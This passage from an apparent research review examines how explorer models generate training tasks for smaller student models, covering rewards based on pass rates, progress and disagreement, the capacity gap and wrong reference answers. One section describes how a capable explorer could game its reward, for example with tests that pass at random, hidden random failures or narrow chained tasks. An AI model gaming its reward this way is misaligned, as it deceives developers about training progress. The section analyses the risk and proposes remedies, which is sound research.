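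Hu and colleagues used this measure to compare questions while keeping the answer source fixed. They generated 50,000 problems and trained students on different selections of 3,000, always with eight answers per problem from the same 8B reasoning model. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the student trained on the hardest selection scored 39.3%, compared with 36.3% for a random selection and 32.4% for the easiest. Harder problems also get longer answers, but length does not explain the whole difference. The medium-difficulty selection had answers about as long as those in the hardest selection, but its student scored 36.4%.

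The full method produced 100,000 problems, each with one answer from the 235B model. For comparison, another 8B student trained on 28,000 human-written problems, each with four answers from the same model.

| Training data for the 8B student | LiveCodeBench | USACO |
|---|---|---|
| 112,000 answers to 28,000 human-written problems | 56.5 | 41.3 |
| 100,000 answers to 100,000 new problems | 59.4 | 43.5 |
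| Both sets | 65.2 | 49.9 |

USACO is a set of problems from an American programming contest. Training on the new problems raised the student's score two to three points more than training on the human-written ones, even though the same model answered both sets. But the new set had more than three times as many different problems, which may explain its advantage. The student trained on it also wrote answers about 50% longer, which probably helped. The jump in score from training on both sets is harder to interpret, because the student then had roughly twice as much data.

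A separate test compared explorers by training a 7B student on 20,000 problems from each. The student scored 36.1% with the untrained 14B model's problems, 37.5% with GPT-4o's and 37.9% with the trained 14B model's. All three explorers used the method for choosing harder combinations of concepts. Without it, GPT-4o's problems brought the student to only 34.9%. Choosing the concepts well and training the explorer each made more difference than replacing the untrained 14B model with GPT-4o. The trained model's lead of 0.4 points is too small to support Hu and colleagues' claim that it writes better problems than GPT-4o. Matching GPT-4o is still a good result for a 14B model, though GPT-4o judged the difficulty of its training examples.

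The benefit was smaller when the student learned from its own attempts instead of a large model's demonstrations. Reinforcement learning raised a 7B student from 14.3% to 17.3% with human-written problems, to 17.6% with problems from an older synthetic method, and to 18.6% with problems from QueST. An 8B model's majority answers served as the reference answers.

*MathAgent* (2026) applies a similar control to mathematics. A single 72B model answered the problems in every dataset once, with no filter for mistakes, and a 7B student trained on each dataset separately. MathAgent's problems still produced the best student, and did so again under a form of preference optimization in which the student had to find its own solutions. There is therefore fairly good evidence that better questions help in their own right, though the gains in QueST are modest.

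### Changing the answers to the same questions

The answers can make a much larger difference. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5B mathematics model on correct solutions to the MATH training problems. Training on its own solutions raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 62.6% to 63.4%, while training on solutions from a version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2%, close to that version's own 74.8%. Both models were the same size, so a good source of answers need not be large.

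The teacher's strength mattered more in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), where the student learns to write proofs that a program meets its specification. The paper compares examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples from o4-mini, a lighter commercial model. With 100 attempts, the student proved 39% of the benchmark's tasks after learning from Claude and 15% after learning from o4-mini. With 600 attempts and a chance to fix errors, the figures were 49% and 22%. This is one of the largest effects of a stronger teacher in this literature, but part of it may come from the questions, because the teacher also generates tasks.

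Even when all the answers are correct, which ones the student learns from can decide whether training works. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, collected verified answers from 30 models to the same mathematics questions and tried eight ways of choosing among them. A 7B student scored from about 20% to 89% on GSM8K, depending only on which correct answers it was trained on. The best method favoured answers that were already fairly predictable to the student. The main comparison doesn't include the untrained student, so it can't show whether the lowest scores reflect damage from training.

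Good questions with reference answers may also teach a student model about as much as worked solutions do. In *Socratic-Geo* (2026), a system for geometry problems, a student that imitated worked solutions to 2,500 problems scored 47.4%, while one that practised on the same problems by reinforcement learning scored 49.1%.

### The capacity gap

A stronger model can be a worse source of answers. In Ask to Distill, a 4B student did worse with answers from a 30B model than with answers from a 4B one, and several other experiments have found a similar capacity gap.

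*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of different teachers on ten students with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each student learned from teachers' solutions to the MATH training problems. One comparison was between a 72B teacher and a 3B teacher. The other was between two 32B teachers, one that wrote long solutions that reconsidered earlier steps and one that wrote short, direct solutions. The table shows the differences in the Qwen2.5 students' average scores across five mathematics benchmarks.

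| Student | 72B teacher compared with 3B teacher | Long solutions compared with short ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5B | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| 3B | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| 7B | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| 14B | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| 32B | +6.5 | +13.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models of up to 3B parameters do not consistently benefit from larger teachers, but their figures show a clear penalty only for the 0.5B student and none at 3B. A 1B Llama student lost 1.9 points with the larger teacher, while a 3B one gained 1.6. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so one extra correct answer can move the average by half a point or more, and the differences for the 1.5B and 3B Qwen students are close to zero. Long solutions hurt the students more than larger teachers did, which suggests that the style of an answer matters more than the size of the model that wrote it.

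Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and found that most of the students did worse after training than before it. The original comparison had therefore mainly measured which teacher did less harm. Li and colleagues had also proposed mixing solutions from strong and weak teachers, and reported that a 3B student gained about six points from this. But the mixed runs made a tenth as many updates to the student's weights. When the number of updates was matched, a 7B student trained only on the large teacher's solutions did at least as well as one trained on the mix.

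A second objection is that Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers solved, whereas a developer would keep everything the strong teacher got right. Keeping only the shared problems makes the comparison of solutions fair, but it removes a strong teacher's main advantage.

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore let each teacle keep all its correct solutions and chose tasks on which small models had room to improve. These were 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers beat the students, models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, by more than 30 points on average. Training helped consistently on 11 tasks when the teachers were 14B and 72B models, and on 10 when they were the two 32B models, one writing short solutions and the other long ones. Signs of a capacity gap appeared in 8 of the 11 and 2 of the 10. But on the two tasks where one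 teacher was much better than the other, students of every size did at least as well with the better teacher.

One of these tasks was to complete a sequence of brackets. The 72B teacher solved 90 of the training examples and the 14B teacher solved 49, and the 72B teacher's students scored 18.5 points higher on average. When both teachers' students trained only on the 44 examples that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.3 points, so the stronger teacher had helped mostly by solving more examples.

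Kajitsuka and colleagues recommend using the better teacher when the difference in performance is large and training is known to help. The advice is sensible, but it is based on two tasks, most results come from single runs, and each test had only about 100 questions. Across all 15 tasks, students of the 72B teacher averaged 68.0% and students of the 14B teacher 67.5%. When students were trained only on the examples the teachers shared, those of the 14B teacher were ahead by 1.4 points. The teacher five times as large therefore gave almost no average gain, and that gain came from covering more questions. This also makes it harder to separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers, because a question that the answer source cannot solve is left out of the student's training data.

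The capacity gap may come from a mismatch that a developer can repair. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, keep the strong teacher but train it to write solutions the student can follow. For each solution, the teacher receives a reward with three parts:

R = a × closeness to the student's predictions + b × brevity + c × correctness,

where a, b and c are fixed weights. The first part concentrates at first on the words where the two models differ most. The second penalizes routine steps more than uncertain ones, so the teacher does not drop the steps that matter. After this training, the student learns from the teacher in the usual way.

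On a task about dates, simply making the teacher imitate the student lowered the teacher's accuracy from 59.2% to 43.8%, and its students got better at first and then worse. With TeacherGRPO, a 3B teacher's average over four reasoning benchmarks rose slightly, from 67.9% to 69.4%. Its 0.5B students gained an average of 4.9 points over three methods of distillation, calculated from the published scores, and the 270-million-parameter students of a 1B teacher gained 3.0. The paper's text gives gains of 7.4 and 3.6, which do not match its table. On competition mathematics, the 0.5B students gained between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Lei and colleagues tested only students of 0.5B or smaller, the only range where Li and colleagues found a clear penalty for large teachers.

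### Answers that bring new knowledge

A student's accuracy on a single attempt can rise because it has become more reliable at problems it could already solve. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues distinguish this from being able to solve more problems, which they measure by giving the student 256 attempts at each one. They compared three versions of a 1.5B mathematics model. The first had no further training. The second, released by DeepSeek, was trained on about 800,000 responses from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained the third on a 32B model's correct solutions to MATH problems, using only problems that the first had solved at least once in 256 attempts.

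The third model was meant to pick up the stronger model's way of reasoning without new mathematical knowledge. Its single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but its advantage over the untrained model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. It never solved some problems that the untrained model had occasionally solved. The DeepSeek model kept its advantage. With 256 attempts it solved 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems, while the untrained model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512.

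Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the range of problems a student can solve only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment supports this but does not isolate the cause. The DeepSeek model had at least 26 times as many examples, a different teacher and different questions. Its lead on AIME was four problems. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) cites a similar finding from later work, that a stronger teacher helps when it has abilities the student lacks and reasons in a compatible way.

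In this account, strong answers widen a student's range when they are attached to questions it cannot yet answer. SOAR's students also widened their range, even though most of the answers to their practice questions were wrong, so strong answers are not the only way to do this.

The distinction also matters for Self-Challenging Agents, which accepts a task only if the explorer's own solution works. An 8B explorer can therefore set only tasks it has solved. Zhou and colleagues found that their students mostly learned the quirks of each environment, such as asking for a customer's email address and postcode before opening an account. A 70B explorer could supply working solutions to tasks that the 8B model has never solved. Nobody ran the experiment with the 70B model writing the tasks. If new knowledge is what widens a student's range, that experiment would give a larger explorer the best chance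 of showing an advantage.

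## How tasks are fitted to what the student can learn

A large explorer can set tasks that a small student has never solved, but under GRPO the student learns nothing from a task it fails on every attempt. The explorer's extra knowledge therefore helps only if the explorer has a signal of which tasks the student can learn from. Developers mainly use the student's pass rate, its measured progress, or its disagreement with the answer source as this signal.

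| Signal | Simplest form of the reward | Work needed to score a question | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate pass rate | s(1 − s), where s is the share of attempts that pass | Several attempts by the student | Questions that the student passes by luck, or one narrow type of question at the right difficulty |
| Progress | Accuracy after training minus accuracy before | Training the student and testing it before and after | Questions that help only on the test that measures progress |
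| Disagreement | Gap between the two models' token probabilities | One attempt, which the answer source rates token by token | Questions that are repetitive, confusing or lead to long responses |

### Rewarding an intermediate pass rate

Suppose the student solves a question with probability p and makes G independent attempts, of which a share s pass. The reward s(1 − s) is zero if all or none of the attempts pass, and highest if half of them do. Since s depends partly on luck, the explorer can only aim for a high average reward. The average of s is p. Its variance is p(1 − p)/G, so the average of s² is p² + p(1 − p)/G. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

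E[s(1 − s)] = p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G).

The expected reward is highest at a pass rate of 50%, however many attempts the student makes. With eight attempts, it is about 0.22 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.14 at 20% and 0.02 at 2%. Socratic-Zero's utility function is a similar curve centred on 50%.

A theoretical result also supports favouring such questions. When attempts are scored only as right or wrong, s(1 − s) is the variance of their rewards. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this variance sets a lower bound on the student's expected improvement from training on the question.

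Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared difficulties by training an 8B student on 3,036 programming problems of a single difficulty at a time. Easy problems, with pass rates of 81% to 91%, brought quick gains, but performance on harder test problems apparently suffered. Hard problems, at 5% to 16%, gave so few successes that learning was slow. Medium problems, at 41% to 59%, gave the best balance. But the pass rates came from a 120B model told to reason only briefly, so the 8B student's own pass rate on the medium problems was probably well below 50%.

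Measuring the pass rate takes little extra computing, since the same attempts can serve as training data, but the measurement is noisy. If a student's true pass rate is 50%, the rate observed over eight attempts has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Sancaktar and colleagues found eight attempts too few and used 32, which halves the standard deviation.

Some loops aim for harder questions. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train a 32B coding model both to plant bugs in real software projects and to repair them. As explorer, the model works out how to run a project's tests, breaks some of the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. A program then checks that the tests passed before the change, that some of them now fail, and that every altered file contributes to the failures.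 As student, the same model receives the broken project and the missing tests. The explorer's reward is

- −1 if the bug fails the program's checks,
- −0.8 if the student repairs it on every attempt or on none,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

The last line favours bugs that the student rarely repairs. But if repairs are too rare, all eight attempts will probably fail and the explorer will incur the penalty. For a valid bug, the average reward is 1 − 1.8(p + (1 − p)⁸), which is highest when p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues put the best pass rate at around 0.2. The best rate depends on the number of attempts, unlike with s(1 − s). With 64 attempts it would be about 0.06, because a larger set of attempts is more likely to include an occasional success.

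### How a capable explorer could defeat the reward

In chess or Go, a player can win only by playing better than the opponent, so self-play keeps pushing both sides to improve. Wei and colleagues argue that an explorer-student loop lacks this pressure. The explorer does best by holding the pass rate at the target, and a capable enough explorer could do that without teaching the student anything.

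The simplest way for the explorer to exploit its reward is to write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. The student cannot improve its chances, so the explorer keeps earning the highest average reward. Requiring tests to give consistent results would not prevent this. A test could calculate a number from the text of the student's code and pass only certain numbers, so that different repairs would succeed or fail as if by chance. The test could make an exception for the original code to get through the validity checks. Even an explorer that could not alter the tests might hide a random failure in the program, then scramble the rest of the code so that the student could not find it.

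Another strategy, which the paper calls "tunnel vision", does not require control over the tests. If the student finds long multiplication difficult, the explorer can keep setting multiplications and lengthen the numbers whenever the student improves. It can also chain tasks and require the student to get all of them right. A student that solves each task 80% of the time will complete a chain of six about 26% of the time. Once it solves each task 90% of the time, it will complete a chain of thirteen about as often. The pass rate looks ideal throughout, but the student practises only one narrow skill.

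This is the main theoretical argument that a stronger explorer can be worse. These strategies require writing intricate code and predicting where the student will fail, abilities that would normally be reasons to choose a large model as the explorer. A weaker explorer with the same reward may never discover the strategies and may keep writing varied tasks.

Wei and colleagues propose three remedies. The explorer should base its tasks on a large and varied collection of real code or documents. Training should keep it close to its original instructions, so that it learns to write valid tasks of roughly the right difficulty without learning the narrow strategies. Developers who use self-play to improve a model's use of human language should also keep exposing the model to human writing, since two models trained only to understand each other can develop their own conventions. Results from Sancaktar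 and colleagues also support variety. A student trained on 20,000 problems spread over four kinds of task, such as writing a program from examples or predicting a program's output, did better in mathematics than one trained on 20,000 problems of one kind, and was less prone to specialize in easy programming problems.

The argument describes what could happen and is not backed by an experiment comparing explorers of different strengths. Wei and colleagues do not report that their own explorer found any of these strategies, and they note that even a superintelligent explorer might not find them if it did not understand its situation. The danger comes from training the explorer on the reward, so it applies much less to a large model with fixed weights that is only asked for useful exercises.

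In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the pass-rate reward had hardly any effect. An explorer that received +1 for a valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, with no information about the student's success, was almost as useful. They suggest that a single noisy number gives the explorer too little information about what made a bug hard. The instructions to the explorer mattered more. When the prompt simply asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Asking it to remove substantial pieces of code, or to undo past changes to the project, produced better training tasks. With these instructions, 150 training steps raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The model also did better than one trained on issue descriptions and tests from human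 sources. These results are good evidence that self-play on real code works, but not that the pass-rate reward improves it.

### Rewarding the student's progress

Rewarding the explorer for the student's progress removes the incentive to set random tests, since these cannot teach the student to solve other problems. SOAR uses this reward, but needs 16 short training runs of the student for each update of the explorer. *CPMöbius* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra runs by measuring progress during the student's normal training.

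Their explorer, the "coach", writes 16 mathematics questions per round. The student, or "player", answers each one 16 times, and its most common answer serves as the reference answer. The loop replaces any question on which fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the answers agree with the reference. After the student has trained on the batch, it takes a fixed test of problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition. The coach's reward for question i is

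R(i) = a(i) × Δ,

where a(i) is the share of the student's answers that match the most common one, and Δ is the change in its accuracy on the AMC problems. If accuracy rises by one percentage point, a question with 75% agreement earns 0.0075. If accuracy falls by one point, the same question earns −0.0075.

This takes far less computing than SOAR's method, but it gives the coach less precise feedback. All 16 questions share the same Δ, so the reward doesn't show which ones helped. After a round that improves accuracy, the questions the student answered most consistently get the highest reward. One update on 16 questions is also unlikely to change accuracy much, so Δ must be noisy.

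The coach had 7 billion parameters in every experiment, and the students had 1.5, 3 or 7 billion. The table compares the results with those of R-Zero, in which a copy of the student writes the questions. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Before training | R-Zero, with a copy as explorer | CPMöbius, with a 7B coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.3 | 27.1 | 28.8 |
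| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 59.5 | Explorer could not be trained | 62.1 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 21.3 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 40.7 |

CPMöbius led R-Zero by 3.8 points with the 7B student, which was the same size as the coach, and by 1.7 points with the first 1.5B student. Most of the 1.7 points came from one benchmark, Minerva. If the coach's size were the main advantage, the lead should have been largest with the smallest students. The two methods differ in several other ways, so this is only weak evidence against a benefit from size. Li and colleagues did not try a smaller coach.

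They did test the coach's preparation and training, using the first 1.5B student. The student reached 28.8 with the full method, 25.3 when the coach's weights stayed fixed during the loop, and 24.9 without the difficulty filter. Leaving out the coach's initial training on 4,000 existing problems hurt most, and the student then reached only 23.7, barely above where it started. The coach, a 7B mathematics model, evidently needed that preparation to write good questions for a 1.5B student.

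There is little sign that the coach learned to imitate AMC problems instead of teaching mathematics in general, although its reward made that possible. The 1.5B student's average on the other five benchmarks rose from 19.8 to 26.8, and students also improved when Li and colleagues measured progress on Minerva or OlympiadBench instead of AMC. They call the method "data-free", but it relies on the 4,000 problems and the AMC answers.

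### Rewarding disagreement with the answer source

On-policy distillation can use questions that the student always gets wrong, so it needs a signal other than the pass rate to choose questions. Ask to Distill, by Sun and colleagues, trains an explorer to write questions that help the student learn the most from the answer source's token probabilities. The explorer starts as a copy of the student, and the weights of the student and the answer source stay fixed while the explorer trains.

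For each new question, the student writes one response, and the answer source gives its own probabilities for each next token. The score of a token is

min(D / D₀, 1) × C.

D, the disagreement, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the tokens that either model ranks among its 16 most likely. D₀ is a fixed scale, set so that about 5% of tokens in a sample reach the maximum. C, the compatibility, is the total probability that the answer source gives to the student's 16 most likely tokens.

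Multiplying D by C distinguishes useful corrections from useless ones. If the answer source gives a high probability to a word that the student ranked fifth, D and C are both high. If the student gave that word almost no probability, D is still high but C is close to zero. The later training adjusts only the student's 16 most likely tokens, so it could not teach the student that word directly.

Adding up the token scores would reward questions that merely lead to long responses. Taking their average would give no credit for a long stretch of useful corrections. Sun and colleagues chose something in between. For a response of L tokens, the explorer's reward is

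R = (sum of token scores / √L) × (1 − 0.3 × L / 7,168) × (1 − q).

The second factor reduces the reward by up to 30% as the response approaches the limit of 7,168 tokens. Even so, at the same average token score, the reward rises with length all the way to the limit. In the third factor, q is the share of the current batch of 64 questions that closely resemble this one, including the question itself. A unique question loses less than 2% of its reward, while questions in a batch of near-copies get no reward. The formula doesn't check that the question has an answer. The two models might disagree because a question is confusing, and only a later filter removes questions with obvious defects, such as missing context.

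To score a question, the student answers it once and the answer source reads the response once. This requires no reference answer and no trial training of the student. Training the explorer for 60 steps therefore takes 3,840 student responses. The trained explorer then writes 20,000 questions, and the filter removes faulty and duplicate questions before the student trains on the rest.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the score predicts learning by training the same student for one update on each of 1,500 existing questions separately. The score had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how far the student moved towards the answer source on other questions, or 0.40 after they controlled for response length, pass rate and the student's uncertainty. The correlations for disagreement alone were 0.73 and 0.39, so compatibility added little to the prediction. However, removing compatibility from the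 explorer's reward lowered a student's accuracy on all three sets of AIME problems tested, in one case by 6.2 points.

The next table shows the results of distillation with questions from different sources. Scores are averages over six benchmarks for mathematics, six for programming and three for agent tasks.

| Task, student and answer source | Student before training | Questions from an untrained copy | Existing questions | Ask to Distill | Answer source itself |
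|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.7B from 4B | 25.7 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 48.4 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B from 1.5B | 38.8 | 48.2 | 50.5 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, 7B from 7B | 58.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 66.0 |
| Programming, 4B from 4B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 39.6 | 41.8 |
| Programming, 4B from 30B | 28.7 | 29.5 | 30.2 | 35.7 | 50.0 |
| Programming, 3B from 32B | 19.7 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 21.2 | 32.0 |
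| Agent tasks, 4B from 4B | 14.4 | 37.3 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 |

Questions from the trained explorer led to higher scores than existing questions in every row. The comparison is reasonably fair, since each score is a mean of three runs. However, Sun and colleagues report the version of each student that did best on AMC or LiveCodeBench, and those benchmarks also count towards the averages.

Fitting the questions to the student did not remove the capacity gap, since the 4B student still did better with the 4B answer source than with the stronger 30B one. Training the explorer added about six points in both cases, compared with using an untrained copy's questions. But it closed 83% of the distance between the student and the 4B source, and only 33% of the distance to the 30B one. With the 32B source and the 3B student, it closed 12%. Perhaps a much stronger model more often favors words that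 the student would not produce, and this form of training cannot teach those words directly.

One test compared two question writers, a copy of the 4B student and the 4B answer source. With the trained copy's questions, the student reached about 35% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above the answer source's own 33.7%. On the introductory and interview-level problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, it reached about 62% and 36%, below the source's 65.6% and 41.0%. Questions from the trained answer source gave similar results, and were slightly better on the introductory problems at some points in training. Sun and colleagues report these results only as training curves, without any measure of uncertainty. The improvement from training the question writer looks clear, but the curves aren't enough to tell which of the two trained question writers was better.

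### Training the explorer or prompting it

The untrained question writers in that test never saw how the student performed. A developer could instead put the student's results in a large model's prompt without updating its weights. This would also avoid the incentive to exploit a reward.

Sancaktar and colleagues built such a system for programming problems. The explorer, GPT-OSS-120B, starts from a piece of existing code and writes a problem. A stand-in for the student attempts it 32 times. The explorer then receives the problem, the pass rate and examples of successful and failed attempts, and writes a new version. For example, it is instructed to make the problem harder if the pass rate is above 65% and easier if it is zero. It does this for six turns.

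For example, the explorer produced one sequence of problems by simplifying a hard one. The easy version is to find the smallest angle between two compass bearings. The medium version is to find the narrowest sector that contains every bearing in a list. The hard version is to find that sector at every point in a network, using the directions of the point's outgoing links as the bearings.

Revising a problem over several turns produced about four times as many usable problems as writing the same number independently. Some of this gain may come from the explorer using the extra turns to fix formatting errors, rather than from the student's results. Adding 20,000 of these problems to 25,000 real ones improved the programming results of students with 8 and 32 billion parameters. One 8B student did better on most measures with this mixture than with 81,000 real problems.

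The stand-in was GPT-OSS-120B itself, set to reason less, rather than one of the models that later trained on the problems. So the explorer did not need the real student's results to write useful problems. Sancaktar and colleagues expect further gains from using the real student but did not test this. They compared related sequences of easy, medium and hard problems with unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The sequences helped the student solve the harder training problems but had only a marginal effect on benchmarks.

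A pass rate in the prompt can also mislead the explorer. In one published example, the explorer had written a complicated scheduling puzzle with dependencies and deadlines. All eight of the stand-in's attempts passed, though its programs ignored most of the puzzle. One only added up the durations and compared the total with the time limit. The programs passed because the correct output was "True" for all five test inputs. The explorer then began adjusting the difficulty of a problem that the stand-in had not really solved.

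Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, found that a simple prompt was not enough. Their student was also GPT-OSS-120B, and their explorers included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They began with about 78,000 existing mathematics problems. The student solved 88% of these either in all eight attempts or in none, so those problems gave it nothing to learn from. Keeping only the others would discard the hardest problems, which require skills the student lacks. Lu and colleagues therefore use hard problems as models for new ones:

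1. A large model solves a hard problem, splits it into as many as three easier ones, and may split those again, up to three levels deep. It keeps a split only if seeing the solved parts helps a weaker model with the whole.
2. It writes harder variants of the simplest parts.
3. It combines these variants, level by level, into new problems with the same structure as the original.
4. A filter keeps the problems that the student solves in one to seven of eight attempts, provided that at least one correct solution fits within the token limit.

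The alternative, direct prompting, was to show a large model the hard problem and its solution, ask for variations and apply the same filter. Many of the variations were shallow, such as ones that changed only the numbers or the setting. Both methods were tested on about 1,250 problems that the student had failed eight times. Direct prompting produced at least one usable new problem for 43.8% of them, compared with 74.7% for the structured method.

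| Training data for GPT-OSS-120B | Average over eight mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2 |
| All 78,000 existing problems | 62.3 |
| Existing problems with mixed results | 67.0 |
| Variations from direct prompting, filtered | 66.8 |
| Problems from the structured method, filtered | 69.8 |

In a smaller test, all the new problems came from the same set of originals. The untrained student averaged about 56% on four sets of contest problems. Training on the originals raised this to 65.3%, the prompted variations to 63.9%, and the structured ones to 69.2%. The prompted variations therefore helped, but no more than the originals did.

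Part of the improvement probably came from finishing more answers within the token limit, which was 16,000 per answer for all the scores in the table. With a limit of 32,000, the untrained model scored 75.9 and the one trained on structured problems scored 77.4, so the advantage fell from more than eight points to 1.5. On a harder set of 47 contest problems, the advantage was still 10.9 points.

These results show that an explorer with fixed weights can write useful tasks if it follows a good procedure and its output is filtered using the student's results. The tasks may not even need to be fitted closely to one student. The problems that Lu and colleagues selected for GPT-OSS-120B also raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash from 72.4 to 77.9, although difficulty varies between models. When they switched to another model, 32.3% of problems moved between the categories of always, sometimes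 and never solved.

The case for training the explorer is strongest when it is small, like the 4B question writer in Ask to Distill and the 7B coach in CPMöbius. A large model may follow an elaborate procedure that a small one could not. If so, training and size would partly substitute for each other. None of these studies compares a small trained explorer with a large one that receives the same student's results in its prompt.

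### Diminishing returns over rounds

An explorer that adapts to the student should in principle remain useful as the student improves. Sun and colleagues tested this with the 4B student and the 30B answer source, training a new explorer for the current student before each round. The student's average score on three programming benchmarks rose from 29.0 to 40.5 after the first round, 40.8 after the second and 41.0 after the third, still far below the answer source's 55.6. These are the best scores at any point in each round, so they may overstate even the small later gains. Sun and colleagues suggest that the first round uses up most of the corrections the student can learn, and that new ones are then harder to find.

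Other loops have behaved differently. Socratic-Zero made its largest gain in the third round. In the bug-repair experiments, continued self-play worked better than training only on bugs from earlier runs, although the model in the self-play loop also learned from planting bugs.

Chu and colleagues trace an early plateau to the judge. Their explorer's reward is one minus the judge's average score for the student's answers, less a penalty for repetitive questions. The student then trains on the questions whose answers received the most varied scores. J-Zero also trains the judge, an 8B reward model, on pairs of answers in which one should be better. In some pairs, the student's answer should be better than the explorer's, because only the student has been trained to answer. In others, an answer assembled from separately solved parts should be better than one written in a single attempt. This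 second assumption was poor in the first round, when Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of pairs, but the figure later rose to 70–80%.

With a 4B student, J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and the related method G-Zero peaked in the second round. In a version of J-Zero where the judge's weights stayed fixed, the student kept pace with the full method for about three rounds, then levelled off. It finished 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The explorer was still adapting in that version, so a judge that can no longer tell good answers from better ones can hold the student back even when the tasks keep changing.

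Rounds differ in size, so the number of rounds is not a fair measure of how long a method keeps working. A round of J-Zero trains the student for only 15 steps, whereas a round of Ask to Distill makes two passes through a bank of thousands of questions. One large round may therefore achieve as much as ten rounds of another method.

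## How invalid tasks and wrong answers reach the student

The student's pass rate can be the same on an ambiguous task as on one at the right level, and the same on an impossible task as on one that is too hard. Some of the explorer's mistakes therefore get into the training data. Their effect on the student depends on the kind of mistake.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example | What the student learns from rewarded attempts |
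|---|---|---|
| Impossible or ambiguous task | Cancel an order that does not exist, or "the Tuesday booking" when there are two | Nothing if the task is impossible. If it is ambiguous, to guess the reading the explorer had in mind |
| Wrong reference answer | The reference answer to 17 × 6 is 112 | Nothing if it never gives that answer. Otherwise, to give it more often |
| Check that passes bad work | The tests for a sorting program use only lists that are already sorted | To do just enough to pass |
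| Area the explorer never visits | No errand in an online shop involves a refund | Nothing about refunds |

A student that imitates worked solutions has less protection, because it learns to reproduce a wrong solution even if it would never have come up with that solution on its own.

Defects can also combine. If a task is impossible but its check is easy to fool, the student is rewarded only for fooling the check. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with unreliable rewards, predicts that tests for programming problems will become less thorough as the problems get harder. Chen and colleagues add in their survey that when a model writes both code and its tests, the tests tend to share the code's errors. Checks can also reject correct answers, for instance by failing to recognize that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, which teaches the student to avoid correct answers.

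Areas the larger model never explored are the hardest to notice because they leave no suspicious attempts to inspect. Filtering can't fill these gaps because it only removes tasks.

### What a wrong reference answer does

Under GRPO, a wrong reference answer changes the student only if the student sometimes gives that answer. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call wrong reference answers "active" if the student sometimes gives them and "inactive" if it never does. They replaced some of the correct answers to 800 mathematics problems with wrong ones and trained a 4B Qwen3 model on the problems. The active replacements were wrong answers from the model's own attempts, and the inactive ones were strings it was very unlikely to write. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three others that test general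 reasoning and knowledge.

| Share of wrong answers | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Before training, the student scored 24.8 in mathematics and 27.7 in the other subjects. Training helped a great deal even with 90% inactive errors, which left only 80 usable problems, but with 90% active errors it made the student worse than before. At error rates between 30% and 70%, mathematics scores differed by less than two points between the two kinds of error, so the distinction matters less in that range than we would expect from the theory.

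*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that a 7B mathematics model's accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower when it was trained on entirely wrong answers than when it was trained on correct ones. The wrong answers worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. Earlier studies had reported that students learn almost normally from entirely wrong answers, but Zhu and Kang rechecked one of the datasets behind this claim and found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. They removed these before training their model.

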